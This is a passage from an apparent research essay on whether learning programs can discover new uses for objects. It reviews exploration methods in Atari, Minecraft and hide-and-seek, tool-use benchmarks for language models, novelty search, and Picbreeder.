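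Some of the apparent progress came from better learning programs rather than better bonuses. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) combined several bonuses with the same program and found that pseudo-counts did as well as newer methods, reaching 5,000 points within 200 million frames. Its version of random network distillation left out some techniques that had contributed to the original score, so the comparison was not quite fair to that method. Researchers still work on such bonuses. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), for example, draws the numbers to be predicted from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

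### Remembering the way back

In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) blamed the remaining failures on two problems. They called the first one "detachment". Suppose a learner starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one and then wanders into the eastern one. By the time it has finished there, it has already used up the bonuses along the path to the unexplored half of the western maze, so nothing leads it back.

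The other problem, derailment, arises because programs explore by taking random actions even on the way to a place they already know. If 1% of actions are random and each one is fatal, a program will reach a place 300 actions away only about 5% of the time.

Go-Explore works much like the learner that saves its place at the lock:

1. Keep an archive of the situations reached so far, with the sequence of actions that led to each.
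2. Choose one, favoring those that seem promising, such as those with few visits.
3. Return to it without exploring on the way, usually by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
4. Explore from there with random actions, and add anything new to the archive.
5. When the archive contains good sequences, train a network to reproduce them reliably even when the game varies at random.

The archive needs a rule for what counts as new. The 2019 version reduced each screen to a gray image of 11 by 8 pixels and treated screens as the same if their reduced images matched. Its designers chose the size and the number of shades by trying different settings. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) had the program adjust these settings automatically as it explored. They also tested a version that used facts about the game, such as the character's position, the room number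 and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys. Pitfall, the other game in the table, has only 32 positive rewards in 255 rooms and many small penalties that discourage exploration. PPO is a standard policy-gradient program without an exploration bonus.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| PPO | 2,497 | 0 | Burda and colleagues |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | −3 | Burda and colleagues |
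| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| Go-Explore, reduced screens | 43,791 | 6,954 | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| Go-Explore, facts about the game | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | Ecoffet and colleagues |

The facts about the game multiplied the score by about 40 in Montezuma's Revenge and about 15 in Pitfall. They specified which differences between situations mattered, though they did not include a route to any treasure. Roli and colleagues can fairly count that guidance as a contribution from the designers' ontology. But the version with reduced screens beat the average human at both games without that help.

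Montezuma's Revenge has been solved. The best version of Go-Explore beat the human world record of 1.2 million points, and one trained network frequently passed 40 million once Ecoffet and colleagues removed the time limit. Go-Explore's exploration phase also found action sequences with better-than-human scores in all 55 Atari games they tried.

An experiment with a simulated robot arm is closer to the coconut example. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it earned a reward only when the object was there. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. PPO earned no reward in a billion frames, and neither did a program that got a bonus for reaching rare situations, even though it received the same description of the scene as Go-Explore. That program earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Go-Explore found ways to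 get the object onto all four shelves, including by throwing it, and networks trained on its solutions then succeeded in 99% of trials.

These results count against the idea that a program cannot find a sequence of steps that earns nothing until the last one. They are weaker evidence about gradient descent, because random actions and an archive found the solutions, and gradient descent then made them reliable. Training also raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge, where the trained networks scored 43,791 on average and the sequences from the exploration phase scored 24,758. The method also depended on restoring the simulator to earlier states. A robot in a workshop cannot restore a cracked coconut, so it would have to recreate an earlier situation by its own actions. Ecoffet and colleagues showed that a trained policy can do this in simulated environments.

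### Diamonds in Minecraft

In Minecraft, a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, and making the pickaxe requires obtaining a long series of other items first. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned to mine diamonds without any examples of human play. It trains a network to predict what will happen in the game, then uses sequences of these predictions to improve its policy.

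In each round of play, the program earned a point the first time it obtained each of 12 items: a log, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and the diamond. The designers thus rewarded the intermediate steps, but they did not show the program how to get from one item to the next, which can take many actions. The result shows that gradient-based learning can succeed when rewards are many actions apart, but not that it would have found the diamond without points for the other eleven items. A successor, Dreamer 4, later learned to find diamonds without practicing in the game, entirely from recordings of people who had already found the intermediate steps.

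### Children, adults and programs in the same game

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares people with programs in Crafter, a simpler two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. Twenty-six children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes without being told a goal or shown a score. The children averaged more than 1,300 actions and the adults more than 2,700, while each program trained for a million steps. One type of program earned a bonus for visiting varied situations, another earned one for novelty based on random network distillation, and a third earned points for the game's achievements, such as making a wooden pickaxe.

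The adults explored further than both types of program with intrinsic rewards on all five measures. The novelty-seeking programs did about as well as the children, except that they covered less of the map. Programs that earned points for achievements reached about as many per round, on average, as the adults did, so the learning method itself could master much of the game. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, found that the programs needed more than 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar scores.

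The people, however, already knew what trees and axes were for. Most had also played Minecraft at least once, although that experience seemed to make little difference. The programs received labels for the objects around them instead of raw images, but a program cannot learn from the label "tree" alone that wood is useful. The comparison therefore measures prior knowledge as well as exploration.

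The programs rewarded for variety achieved less of it than the others. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that these programs were increasing variety in all the details of their input, while the researchers measured it only in what a player could directly affect. Like Go-Explore's archive, a novelty bonus works only as well as the description of the situation it uses.

Among both adults and children, those who achieved more also scored higher on empowerment. But having a pickaxe gives a player more control over the game, so the correlation does not show that a desire for control led anyone to make one. Lidayan and colleagues did not train a program to seek empowerment, because calculating empowerment would have taken too much computing.

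### Agents that explore an island without a reward

A language model can start a game already knowing something about trees and axes. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed 13 agents based on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent ran for 30 hours. Its instructions described it as curious and easily bored but gave it no task or reward. Every hour, the island reset and the agent lost its working memory, keeping only what it had written in its files. The agents built towers, drew patterns and went bowling with the rock.

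Six of the agents discovered that a cube flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump. Cloos and colleagues had built the island without knowing that it allowed this. One agent guessed that a thrown object keeps some of the thrower's speed, predicted that a throw while falling would go less far, and confirmed it. When the researchers deleted every mention of the technique from one agent's files, that agent took 19 minutes to land a cube on the highest point, up from 60 seconds.

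The researchers then gave the experienced agents and 13 newcomers the same tasks. In an hour, the experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, while the newcomers averaged 3.5. Notes could also preserve mistakes. One agent had recorded that it could not stack cubes reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers erased this belief.

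The throw was new to the island's designers, which is more than most such experiments can show. But people have long known that a moving thrower adds speed to a throw, and the language model's training text probably included that idea. Gradient descent had trained the model earlier, but it did none of the learning on the island, where the model proposed what to try and what to write down while its parameters stayed fixed. The middle claim concerns methods that improve a fixed score by local steps, and it is unclear whether this system as a whole is one of them. At the least, a gradient-trained model does not need a reward for each new task to find useful intermediate steps.

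### Searching for something to learn from

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that exploring within one environment is not enough. A fixed dataset or simulator covers only part of the world, and a learner gains nothing more from it after mastering it. A learner also gains nothing from one that is far too hard. They therefore propose an inner loop, in which a program trains on the data it has, and an outer loop, in which it looks for new data or environments at the edge of its abilities. Their example is a virtual assistant that can search the web, buy products and order taxis, and that would soon become outdated if it learned only from a fixed set of conversations.

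A policy-gradient estimate is more likely to be nonzero when a task is at the edge of a program's ability, so that it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Suppose the program makes eight attempts at a task, earns 1 or 0 for each, and subtracts the average reward from each result. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the estimate is zero. When each attempt has a 50% chance of success, a batch of eight contains both outcomes about 99% of the time. When the chance is 1% or 99%, this happens only about 8% of the time. A program that can choose its own tasks can keep picking ones it completes about half the time.

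Jiang and colleagues call one model more general than another if it performs well enough on more tasks in a given set and does at least as well as the other on every task the other can do. They expect a system that keeps becoming more general to overtake any system that does not, but this does not follow from their definition. If the set of tasks is infinite, a program could keep learning new card games forever without learning to cook, and it would never overtake one that can cook. The search has to reach the right kinds of tasks, and novelty alone does not ensure that.

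Their argument also leaves open whether people or the model must do the searching. When engineers notice what a model cannot do and collect data to fix it, the model becomes more general without exploring. This works as long as people can tell what is missing, which is harder when it is a use that nobody has thought of. The agents on the island searched for themselves and found a use that Cloos and colleagues had missed, but only within the world those researchers had built for them.

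## How machines learn what objects can be used for

The agents on the island found a new way to throw a cube, but Cloos and colleagues did not design the island to test affordances. Other researchers have studied affordances directly. Some give a learning program a body and let it discover what it can do with the things around it. Others ask language models to pick or invent unusual uses for household objects.

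### Affordances as pairs of situations and actions

Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a set of states, a set of actions and a rule *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, define affordances in these terms. They start from an intent *I*ₐ, which specifies for each state what action *a* should bring about. The action achieves the intent in state *s*, to within a tolerance ε, if

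½ Σ |*I*ₐ(*s*′ | *s*) − *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The affordance is the set of all pairs (*s*, *a*) that pass this test.

Suppose a robot hits a nut with the intent that it will certainly be open afterwards. If a blow against a steel corner opens the nut 70% of the time, the left side is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so the pair counts as an affordance at any tolerance of 0.3 or more. A blow against a cushion never opens the nut, so the left side is 1 and the pair counts only at a tolerance of 1, which every action meets.

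As with Gibson's postbox, the agent does not have to want the result. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine, which affords making coffee even to an agent that is about to go to sleep. Affordances under this definition also depend on the agent's body, because a stronger arm would change *P*. But the definition identifies affordances only relative to a given intent, which can come from a person, a planner or further learning. It does not explain how an agent would form a new intent. Gibson also counted harmful possibilities, such as falling off a cliff, as affordances. Under the formal definition, falling is an affordance only if it is specified as an intent.

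The definition is mainly meant to save work. A robot beside a wall can ignore the option of moving into it, and a planner that considers only the remaining pairs of states and actions has less to learn. Khetarpal and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse its plans can be. One part of the limit grows with the tolerance, and the other grows with the number of pairs and shrinks with more data. With little data, a shorter list can therefore lead to better plans. Roli and colleagues address the opposite problem of how a use gets onto the list.

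### A robot that makes its own list

*Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation* describes a robot that can add affordances to its own list. The robot has two wheels and moves around a simulated room with nine cylinders. It can push the green ones but not the red ones. Nobody rewards it. It either tries random actions or sets itself the kinds of goals it has recently been getting better at reaching.

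The robot started with an empty list of affordances. After about 25 actions it had an affordance for moving itself, which at first was based only on the speed of its wheels. By action 150 it had wrongly added its position relative to one object. By action 175 it had replaced this with readings from its distance sensor, which can detect obstacles. It first bumped into a cylinder after about 500 actions, and formed an affordance for pushing between actions 600 and 800. It also learned that pushing depends on a cylinder's radius and height, which determine how much force the robot needs.

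In most of the ten runs, the robot had 12 affordances after 4,000 actions. The researchers had expected three of them: moving, pushing an object, and pushing one object with another. They describe the other nine as valid but unintended, based on correlations they had not foreseen. The robot adds an affordance on little evidence and deletes it if further exploration shows it was a mistake.

Pushing one object with another is a simple case of tool use, and the robot was good at it after 2,100 actions. A program called CURIOUS, which also sets its own goals, needed 32,000 actions to do as well. Three standard reinforcement-learning programs had not learned the task after 50,000 actions, even with extra reward for moving in the right direction. This is good evidence that a program can discover a simple way to use a tool without being rewarded for it. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent,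 because much of the robot's advantage came from planning, and the researchers describe only one part of the system as a neural network, the part that predicts which objects an affordance applies to. The robot also received a list of the objects and their properties, so it had to learn that radius mattered but not that objects have a radius.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI, in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, relied much more on gradients. Two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps. For roughly the first 40% of each game, the hiders could prepare while the seekers were unable to move, and nobody scored. At each moment after that, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. The agents could move,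 grab objects and lock them in place, but earned nothing for doing so. A policy-gradient program trained both teams, which went through six stages:

1. The seekers learned to chase the hiders, who learned to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by moving boxes into doorways and locking them there.
3. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push a ramp against a shelter and climb over the wall.
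4. About 10 million games after that, the hiders learned to move the ramps out of reach and lock them before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.
6. The hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last, but the seekers then learned a trick that the researchers called "box surfing". The simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground, so an agent on top of a box could hold on to it and carry it along. The seekers needed about 380 million games of 240 steps each, or about 91 billion steps, to discover this. A person playing one game a minute without stopping would need more than 700 years to play that many.

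The agents had a signal to learn from because every moment after the preparation period earned or lost a point. Which strategies worked also changed as their opponents learned. A ramp is of little use to a seeker until the hiders start building walls. After that, a seeker that happens to climb a ramp wins more often, and training makes it more likely to climb one again. This complicates the middle claim, that no method can find new affordances by improving a fixed score in local steps. The points a given strategy earned changed even though the rule for awarding them stayed the same. Hide-and-seek is therefore clear evidence against the claim only if a game against an improving opponent counts as a fixed score.

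### Whether the simulator already contained the answer

Someone who accepts Roli and colleagues' argument can reply that box surfing was implicit in the simulator, because programmers had written the rule of motion that made it possible and had let the agents grab things.

Box surfing was implicit in the simulator's rules, but as with the simulated coconut, the same standard would make every human invention implicit in the laws of physics. People wrote the simulator, unlike the laws of physics, but that probably doesn't matter to the agents, which had no access to the programmers' knowledge. The programmers didn't know about box surfing either, so they couldn't have passed it on.

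A more important difference is how little the simulator contains. Its boxes cannot break, melt, burn or conduct electricity, and no amount of play could teach an agent that a sharp edge cuts. Objects in a real workshop have far more varied uses, many of which depend on properties that no simulator includes. Hide-and-seek therefore shows that gradient-based learning can find a use its designers had missed, but only in a very simple world and after an enormous amount of practice. Box surfing does not work outside that world, since a person standing on a crate cannot make it glide by pulling on it.

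### Choosing a teapot to draw a circle

Language models can draw on what people have written about objects. In 2023, the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik tested whether this is enough for the models to choose an unusual tool. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) describes the test and repeats it with new questions. One of the original tasks was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The teapot works, although people associate the ruler most closely with a compass.

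Adults chose the suitable object 95.7% of the time, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and the older GPT-3.5 58.9%. Random choice would give 33%. When asked instead which object goes best with the usual tool, GPT-4 scored 83.3% and people 84.9%. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from text "may not be sufficient to achieve tool innovation". Gjerde and colleagues object that the children were further behind the adults than GPT-4 was behind the children, but nobody concluded that children cannot innovate.

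They wrote 20 new questions, each with four options, two of which were misleading. In the second of their two experiments, 296 people in the United Kingdom each took one of three versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Four options | Nine options | Four pictures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o, assessing each option first | 86.0 | not tested | 83.0 |
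| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 | not tested |

When GPT-4o assessed each option before choosing, its score on the standard version was close enough to people's that the difference could be due to chance. Its explanations referred to the relevant properties. Asked how to sweep a floor without a broom, it chose a wig every time in the first experiment, because the strands could act like bristles. GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, on the grounds that wigs are not for cleaning. Both models did very badly when asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The answer was a ruler, which 80% of people chose. The models rejected it as not sharp enough, although a thin, hard edge can cut through a cucumber. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this may be difficult to learn without handling such objects.

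GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the deficit that Yiu and colleagues measured in 2023 is no longer good evidence that language models cannot choose unusual tools. But choosing a tool is easier than inventing one, because the question states the goal and lists only a few objects, one of which is certain to work.

### Writing a solution from scratch

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents 1,683 practical problems to be answered in writing, such as how to heat leftover pizza in a hotel room with items including an iron, a hairdryer and foil. GPT-4 generated the problems, and people checked them. About a fifth have no solution, and a correct answer to one of these explains why.

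On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen answer from a person was right 65.1% of the time and one from GPT-4 62.4% of the time. GPT-4 gave workable solutions slightly more often (60.3% of all answers, against 55.2% for people), but it seldom recognised that a problem could not be solved. At least one of several answers was right on 98.8% of problems for people and 92.3% for GPT-4. Tian and colleagues also examined 200 of GPT-4's failed solutions. The most common mistake (42.4% of all errors) was using a tool in a way that would not physically work, such as stapling duct tape to broken glasses. However, people judged the solutions by reading them, without trying them out.

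Robots have carried out some improvised solutions. In *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (2023), Xu, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write plans and code for robots that already had basic skills such as moving and pushing. To get from one sofa to another, a four-legged robot pushed a surfboard across the gap and walked over it. The plan worked with a real board and a real gap, but using a board as a bridge is an old idea.

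A much larger test, *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), produced far lower scores. The researchers had GPT-5.2 list the parts, properties and possible uses of about 4,000 household objects. For each task, they had the model write a story in which one of those uses would solve a problem, and added other objects as distractions. A fully correct answer names both the right object and the right part of it. On about 14,000 tasks, GPT-5.2 named the right object 52% of the time, but both the object and the part only 18% of the time. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, did better, at 62% and 26%.

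These figures probably understate the models' ability. GPT-5.2 wrote the answer key and still matched it less than a fifth of the time, which suggests that many tasks have more than one reasonable answer. Qian and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing any object that offered a better solution, but a language model made those judgments too. Another model rated how practical the proposed actions were on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2's answers averaged 4.4 when they matched the key and 4.3 when they named a different object. The main results also don't include human scores, and people might do badly too.

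The differences between tasks are more informative. All the models did better on uses that appeared often in the list than on rare ones, as expected if their performance depends on how often people have written about a use. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) proposes a similar test with pictures, in which a model might have to notice that the serrated edge of a key can cut packing tape.

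### Recalling a use or finding it by trial

A language model could choose the teapot without any experience of teapots. Its training text might describe someone tracing around a pot, or the model might infer the use from the familiar facts that the pot has a round base and that a pencil can follow an edge. New questions make the exact answer less likely to be in the text, but they don't rule it out, and they give the model no chance to learn by trying. High scores on the written tests are therefore evidence of recall or inference. The wheeled robot and the hide-and-seek agents had no text to recall, so they must have learned from the results of their own actions.

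*Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) applies a similar condition to language models by removing every helpful name. The model is in a vault with nine to eleven locked doors. Searching a door yields the key to a random door and one of several kinds of shard. One pair of shards, which changes from game to game, combines into a machine that produces the key to any door. Random letters stand for the doors, keys, shards and machine, so the model can't infer from its training text which pair to combine. It can also win without the machine by searching until it has every key. With ten doors, this takes about 39 actions on average, and the model is allowed 47.

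If *C* is the chance that the model collects the right shards, *R* the chance that it then builds the machine, *E* the chance that it wins after building it, and *G* the chance that it wins without building it, its overall chance of success is

*S* = *CRE* + *G*.

Larger models generally won more often, but their *R* tended to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Not building it isn't always a mistake, because searching for keys is quicker in some versions of the game.

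A second experiment shows that a capable model might not look for a tool because it can solve the problem without one. The model had to do a long division and could call up to 20 tools with uninformative names, one of which would return the answer. Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters found that tool 29% of the time, while the version with 27 billion found it only 2% of the time. The larger model rarely tried any tools and solved 157 of 180 problems by hand. When told that exactly one tool could solve the problem, it found the tool 60% of the time, which shows that it was able to search.

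In *CreativityBench*, searching too little hurt models' performance. When models had to request each object's description instead of receiving all the descriptions at once, GPT-5.2's score fell from 14% to 8% on a smaller sample of tasks. Most models looked at only a few objects before answering. When GPT-5.2 chose the wrong object, it had looked at the right one only 8% of the time.

The vault prevents recall, but no property of the shards explains why one pair works, so the model can only try pairs until it finds the right one. With a nut to crack, by contrast, hardness and sharpness give a reason to try one thing before another. A better test would use objects with consistent but unfamiliar physical properties, perhaps in a simulator with altered laws of motion, and compare a model's first attempt with its tenth. The first attempt would show how well its existing knowledge applies, and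 any improvement would show what it had learned by trial. The island experiment came close to this by comparing experienced agents with newcomers, although its physics was familiar.

### Gopnik's view of language models

Alison Gopnik, who has studied for decades how children learn about causes, distinguishes sharply between passing on what people already know and discovering something new. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Gopnik and two colleagues called large models "cultural and social technologies" and compared them with writing, print and markets, which also let people use information that others have gathered. The John Templeton Foundation quotes Gopnik as saying that the familiar story of an artificial being that escapes its maker's control, like the golem of Jewish legend, is "not the correct story" about current systems.

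In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) discusses the golem alongside two other stories, one about stone soup and one about a digital child. In the stone soup folk tale, travelers promise to make soup from stones and persuade the villagers to improve it with carrots, onions and meat. In Gopnik's version, the stones are the algorithms, and the added ingredients are the text, pictures and feedback that people supply.

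High scores on the teapot test do not refute this view, because people have written a great deal about round things and sharp things. The models' tendency to look at only a few objects supports it, since children learn so much by trying things out. The view fits less well with agents such as those on the island, which run their own experiments and keep notes on the results. It also does not extend to every learning program, since the hide-and-seek agents learned to use ramps without being given descriptions of them.

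Gopnik's position is also much more modest than the claim that no algorithm can find new affordances. The title of her 2023 paper with Yiu and Kosoy says that models "Cannot (Yet)" do what children can, and much of her own work describes children's learning with computational models. Her list, *Alison Gopnik Theoretical and Review Papers*, includes a forthcoming study of what guides people's experiments. According to the study's title, children and adults pay attention to how much they can control an effect and how much it varies. Empowerment measures something similar, so designers could try to give a program the same preference if they found a way to calculate it without too much computation.

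## Misleading objectives and search that rewards novelty

A robot that earns nothing until a coconut opens has no signal to follow. Other tasks give a signal, but it points the wrong way. Someone whose fingers are stuck in a Chinese finger trap wants to pull them apart, but pulling tightens the trap. They first have to push their fingers together, which looks like the opposite of progress. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses the trap as an example of a deceptive objective.

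Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley work on evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and copy the best-scoring ones with small random changes. Like gradient descent, these algorithms improve a score in small steps, though they do not calculate a gradient. Lehman and Stanley argue that this fails for ambitious goals because the steps toward such a goal rarely resemble it. The people who developed vacuum tubes were not trying to build computers, and a program that scored early inventions by their likeness to a computer would have discarded vacuum tubes. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they write that "the more ambitious the objective is, the less informative the gradient" will be. If they are right, a better optimiser won't help, because it will follow the same misleading score to a dead end faster.

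This is the most developed form of the middle claim, and it doesn't depend on claims about ontologies or living things. How widely it applies depends on how common deceptive problems are. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the goal in a reasonable time. Following the objective therefore fails on every deceptive problem by definition, so only experiments can show whether the goals people care about are deceptive in this sense.

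### Searching for new behavior

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal when choosing which candidates to copy:

1. Run each candidate and record what it did as a list of numbers, its behavior.
2. Give it a score for how far its behavior is from the most similar behaviors so far.
3. If the score is above a threshold, store the behavior in a permanent archive.
4. Copy the candidates with the highest scores, with small random changes, and repeat.

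The score of a candidate *x* is its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbors μ₁, …, μₖ in the archive and the current population:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ).

Suppose the behavior is the place where a robot stops, the distance is the squared straight-line distance, and *k* is 2. Earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A robot that stops at (1, 1) has its two nearest neighbors at distance 1, so it scores 1. A robot that stops at (5, 0) has its two nearest neighbors at distances 16 and 25, so it scores 20.5 and is more likely to have offspring. Once many robots have stopped near (5, 0), a new robot that stops there no longer scores high.

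Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal, and a small neural network that controlled its movements. Evolution started with very simple networks and gradually added neurons and connections. One version rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, one rewarded novelty, and a third picked parents at random. In the harder maze, dead ends led close to the goal, and the only route to the goal first led away from it. Each run allowed 250,000 trials.

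| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than choosing parents at random. In the medium maze, novelty search was about three times faster than rewarding closeness, taking an average of 18,274 trials compared with 56,334.

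Measuring distance to the goal along the corridors, instead of through the walls, would have removed the deception, because that distance falls steadily on the correct route. But whoever writes that score has to know the route already. The deception therefore comes from the score, not the method of improving it, although for an unsolved problem nobody may be able to write a better score.

Novelty search has a similar weakness. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander into the empty space around the maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2. Robots could now stop in endless new places without learning anything about mazes. The results also depended on how behavior was described. Novelty search still did well with 400 numbers recording the robot's whole path, but with only the robot's distance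 from the goal, it solved the enclosed maze in 11 of 40 runs. That measure treats two robots on opposite sides of the goal as the same if they are equally far from it.

A workshop is more like the maze without walls, because a robot can leave an engine block in countless new positions that have nothing to do with coconuts. Novelty search also does not have to be evolutionary. The exploration bonuses that helped programs in Montezuma's Revenge reward novelty in programs that learn by gradient descent, so the maze results are evidence against following a fixed score more than against using gradients.

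### Keeping the best of each kind

Pure novelty search has no reason to keep improving a behavior after finding it. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keeps a score but lets a candidate compete only with others of its kind:

1. Choose a few features of behavior and divide their possible values into a grid of cells.
2. Generate some random candidates, and record each one's features and score.
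3. Keep the best candidate found so far in each cell.
4. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its candidate with a small change, and test the copy.
5. Put the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds something worse. Return to step 4.

A copy often lands in a different cell from its parent, so a poor solution to one problem can be the ancestor of a good solution to another. The poor solution survives because no other solution in its cell is better. Go-Explore's archive works in much the same way.

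Antoine Cully and colleagues used the method in 2015 to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. Their features were the share of time each leg spent on the ground, divided into five levels, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The search filled about 13,000 of them with different gaits, using a simulation of the undamaged robot. When the researchers then broke a leg of the real robot, it tried promising gaits from the collection and usually found a working one within two minutes. Most gaits in the collection had been useless until then because they were slower than the best one. Collecting them without a purpose allowed the robot to use one later, although the designers had chosen the features and knew that legs can break.

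### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network drew each one by turning the coordinates of a point into a shade or color. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor picked the most appealing, and the site displayed mutated offspring. Visitors could publish a result, and others could continue from it. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports that by then people had published more than 7,000 pictures from over 140,000 generations of breeding, or about 20 per picture. They included recognisable butterflies, cars, apples and faces, although almost all the pictures such networks can draw are shapeless blobs.

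One of the best known is a skull that took 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them were not trying to make a skull.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, turned six such pictures into targets. They used the same evolutionary software, but a program now picked parents by their similarity to the target. Even with 30,000 generations, it never properly reproduced the more complex pictures, and it reproduced simpler ones only with much larger networks than the originals. The software was able to represent every target, since it had already produced each one once. The difference was the new rule for choosing parents, which discarded pictures that didn't look enough like the target, such as doughnuts and dishes when the target was a skull.

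The comparison favours Picbreeder, because its visitors would have been happy with any recognisable picture, while the program had to find one particular skull. Picbreeder shows that searching without a goal can find many good things, but a robot that has to open a coconut needs a particular skill. The visitors also used a lifetime of knowledge to judge which pictures were worth keeping. Secretan and colleagues note that most visitors took little interest in breeding pictures, and that the results were worse than expert designers' work.

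Gradient descent can also reach the target that evolution failed to reach. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network with random starting weights to output the right color at every point of the skull, and it reproduced the picture almost perfectly. A random mutation tries one direction at a time, but the gradient combines the errors at all the points and gives a slope for every weight at once. So a score that is deceptive for one local method need not be deceptive for another. However, the training worked only after the researchers had rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers, and it used the finished skull as a model, which made the task much easier than discovering the picture.

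### The same picture from different networks

Kumar and colleagues then drew each neuron's activity in the two networks as a picture, which is possible because each neuron responds to every point of the original picture. In the evolved network, the left and right halves of these drawings match from the early layers onward, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the halves match only in the final output, and the earlier neurons show irregular patches that look nothing like parts of a skull.

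Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes one thing, such as the shape of an eye, separately in several places, and entangled because unrelated things share the same parts of the network. They compare this representation to a program full of copied and pasted code. In the opposite, a "unified factored representation", the network computes each thing in one place and keeps unrelated things separate.

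Changing one weight at a time shows how the two networks differ. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, nearly every change breaks the symmetry and distorts the picture with no obvious meaning. This could matter for affordances, because a network that represented hardness once could apply it to nuts, ice and engine blocks, while one that had learned about each separately might not connect them. The second network could pass every test on familiar objects and still be poor at finding new uses.

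There is much less evidence for this in large models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when it involved chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such failures become rarer in larger models, but argue that the internal disorder could remain. That is possible, but the skull image can't establish it. They also limit their criticism to "conventional" training, with a fixed network and a single target, and expect evolution toward a single target to produce the same disorder.

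Two later experiments suggest that gradient descent need not produce disordered networks. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, object that the evidence for well-ordered networks is limited because it comes from pictures that people selected. In one experiment, they kept the wiring of an evolved network, gave most of its connections new random weights and trained it by gradient descent. After training, many of its neurons responded symmetrically, although the result was fragile. In the other, they trained ordinary networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343.

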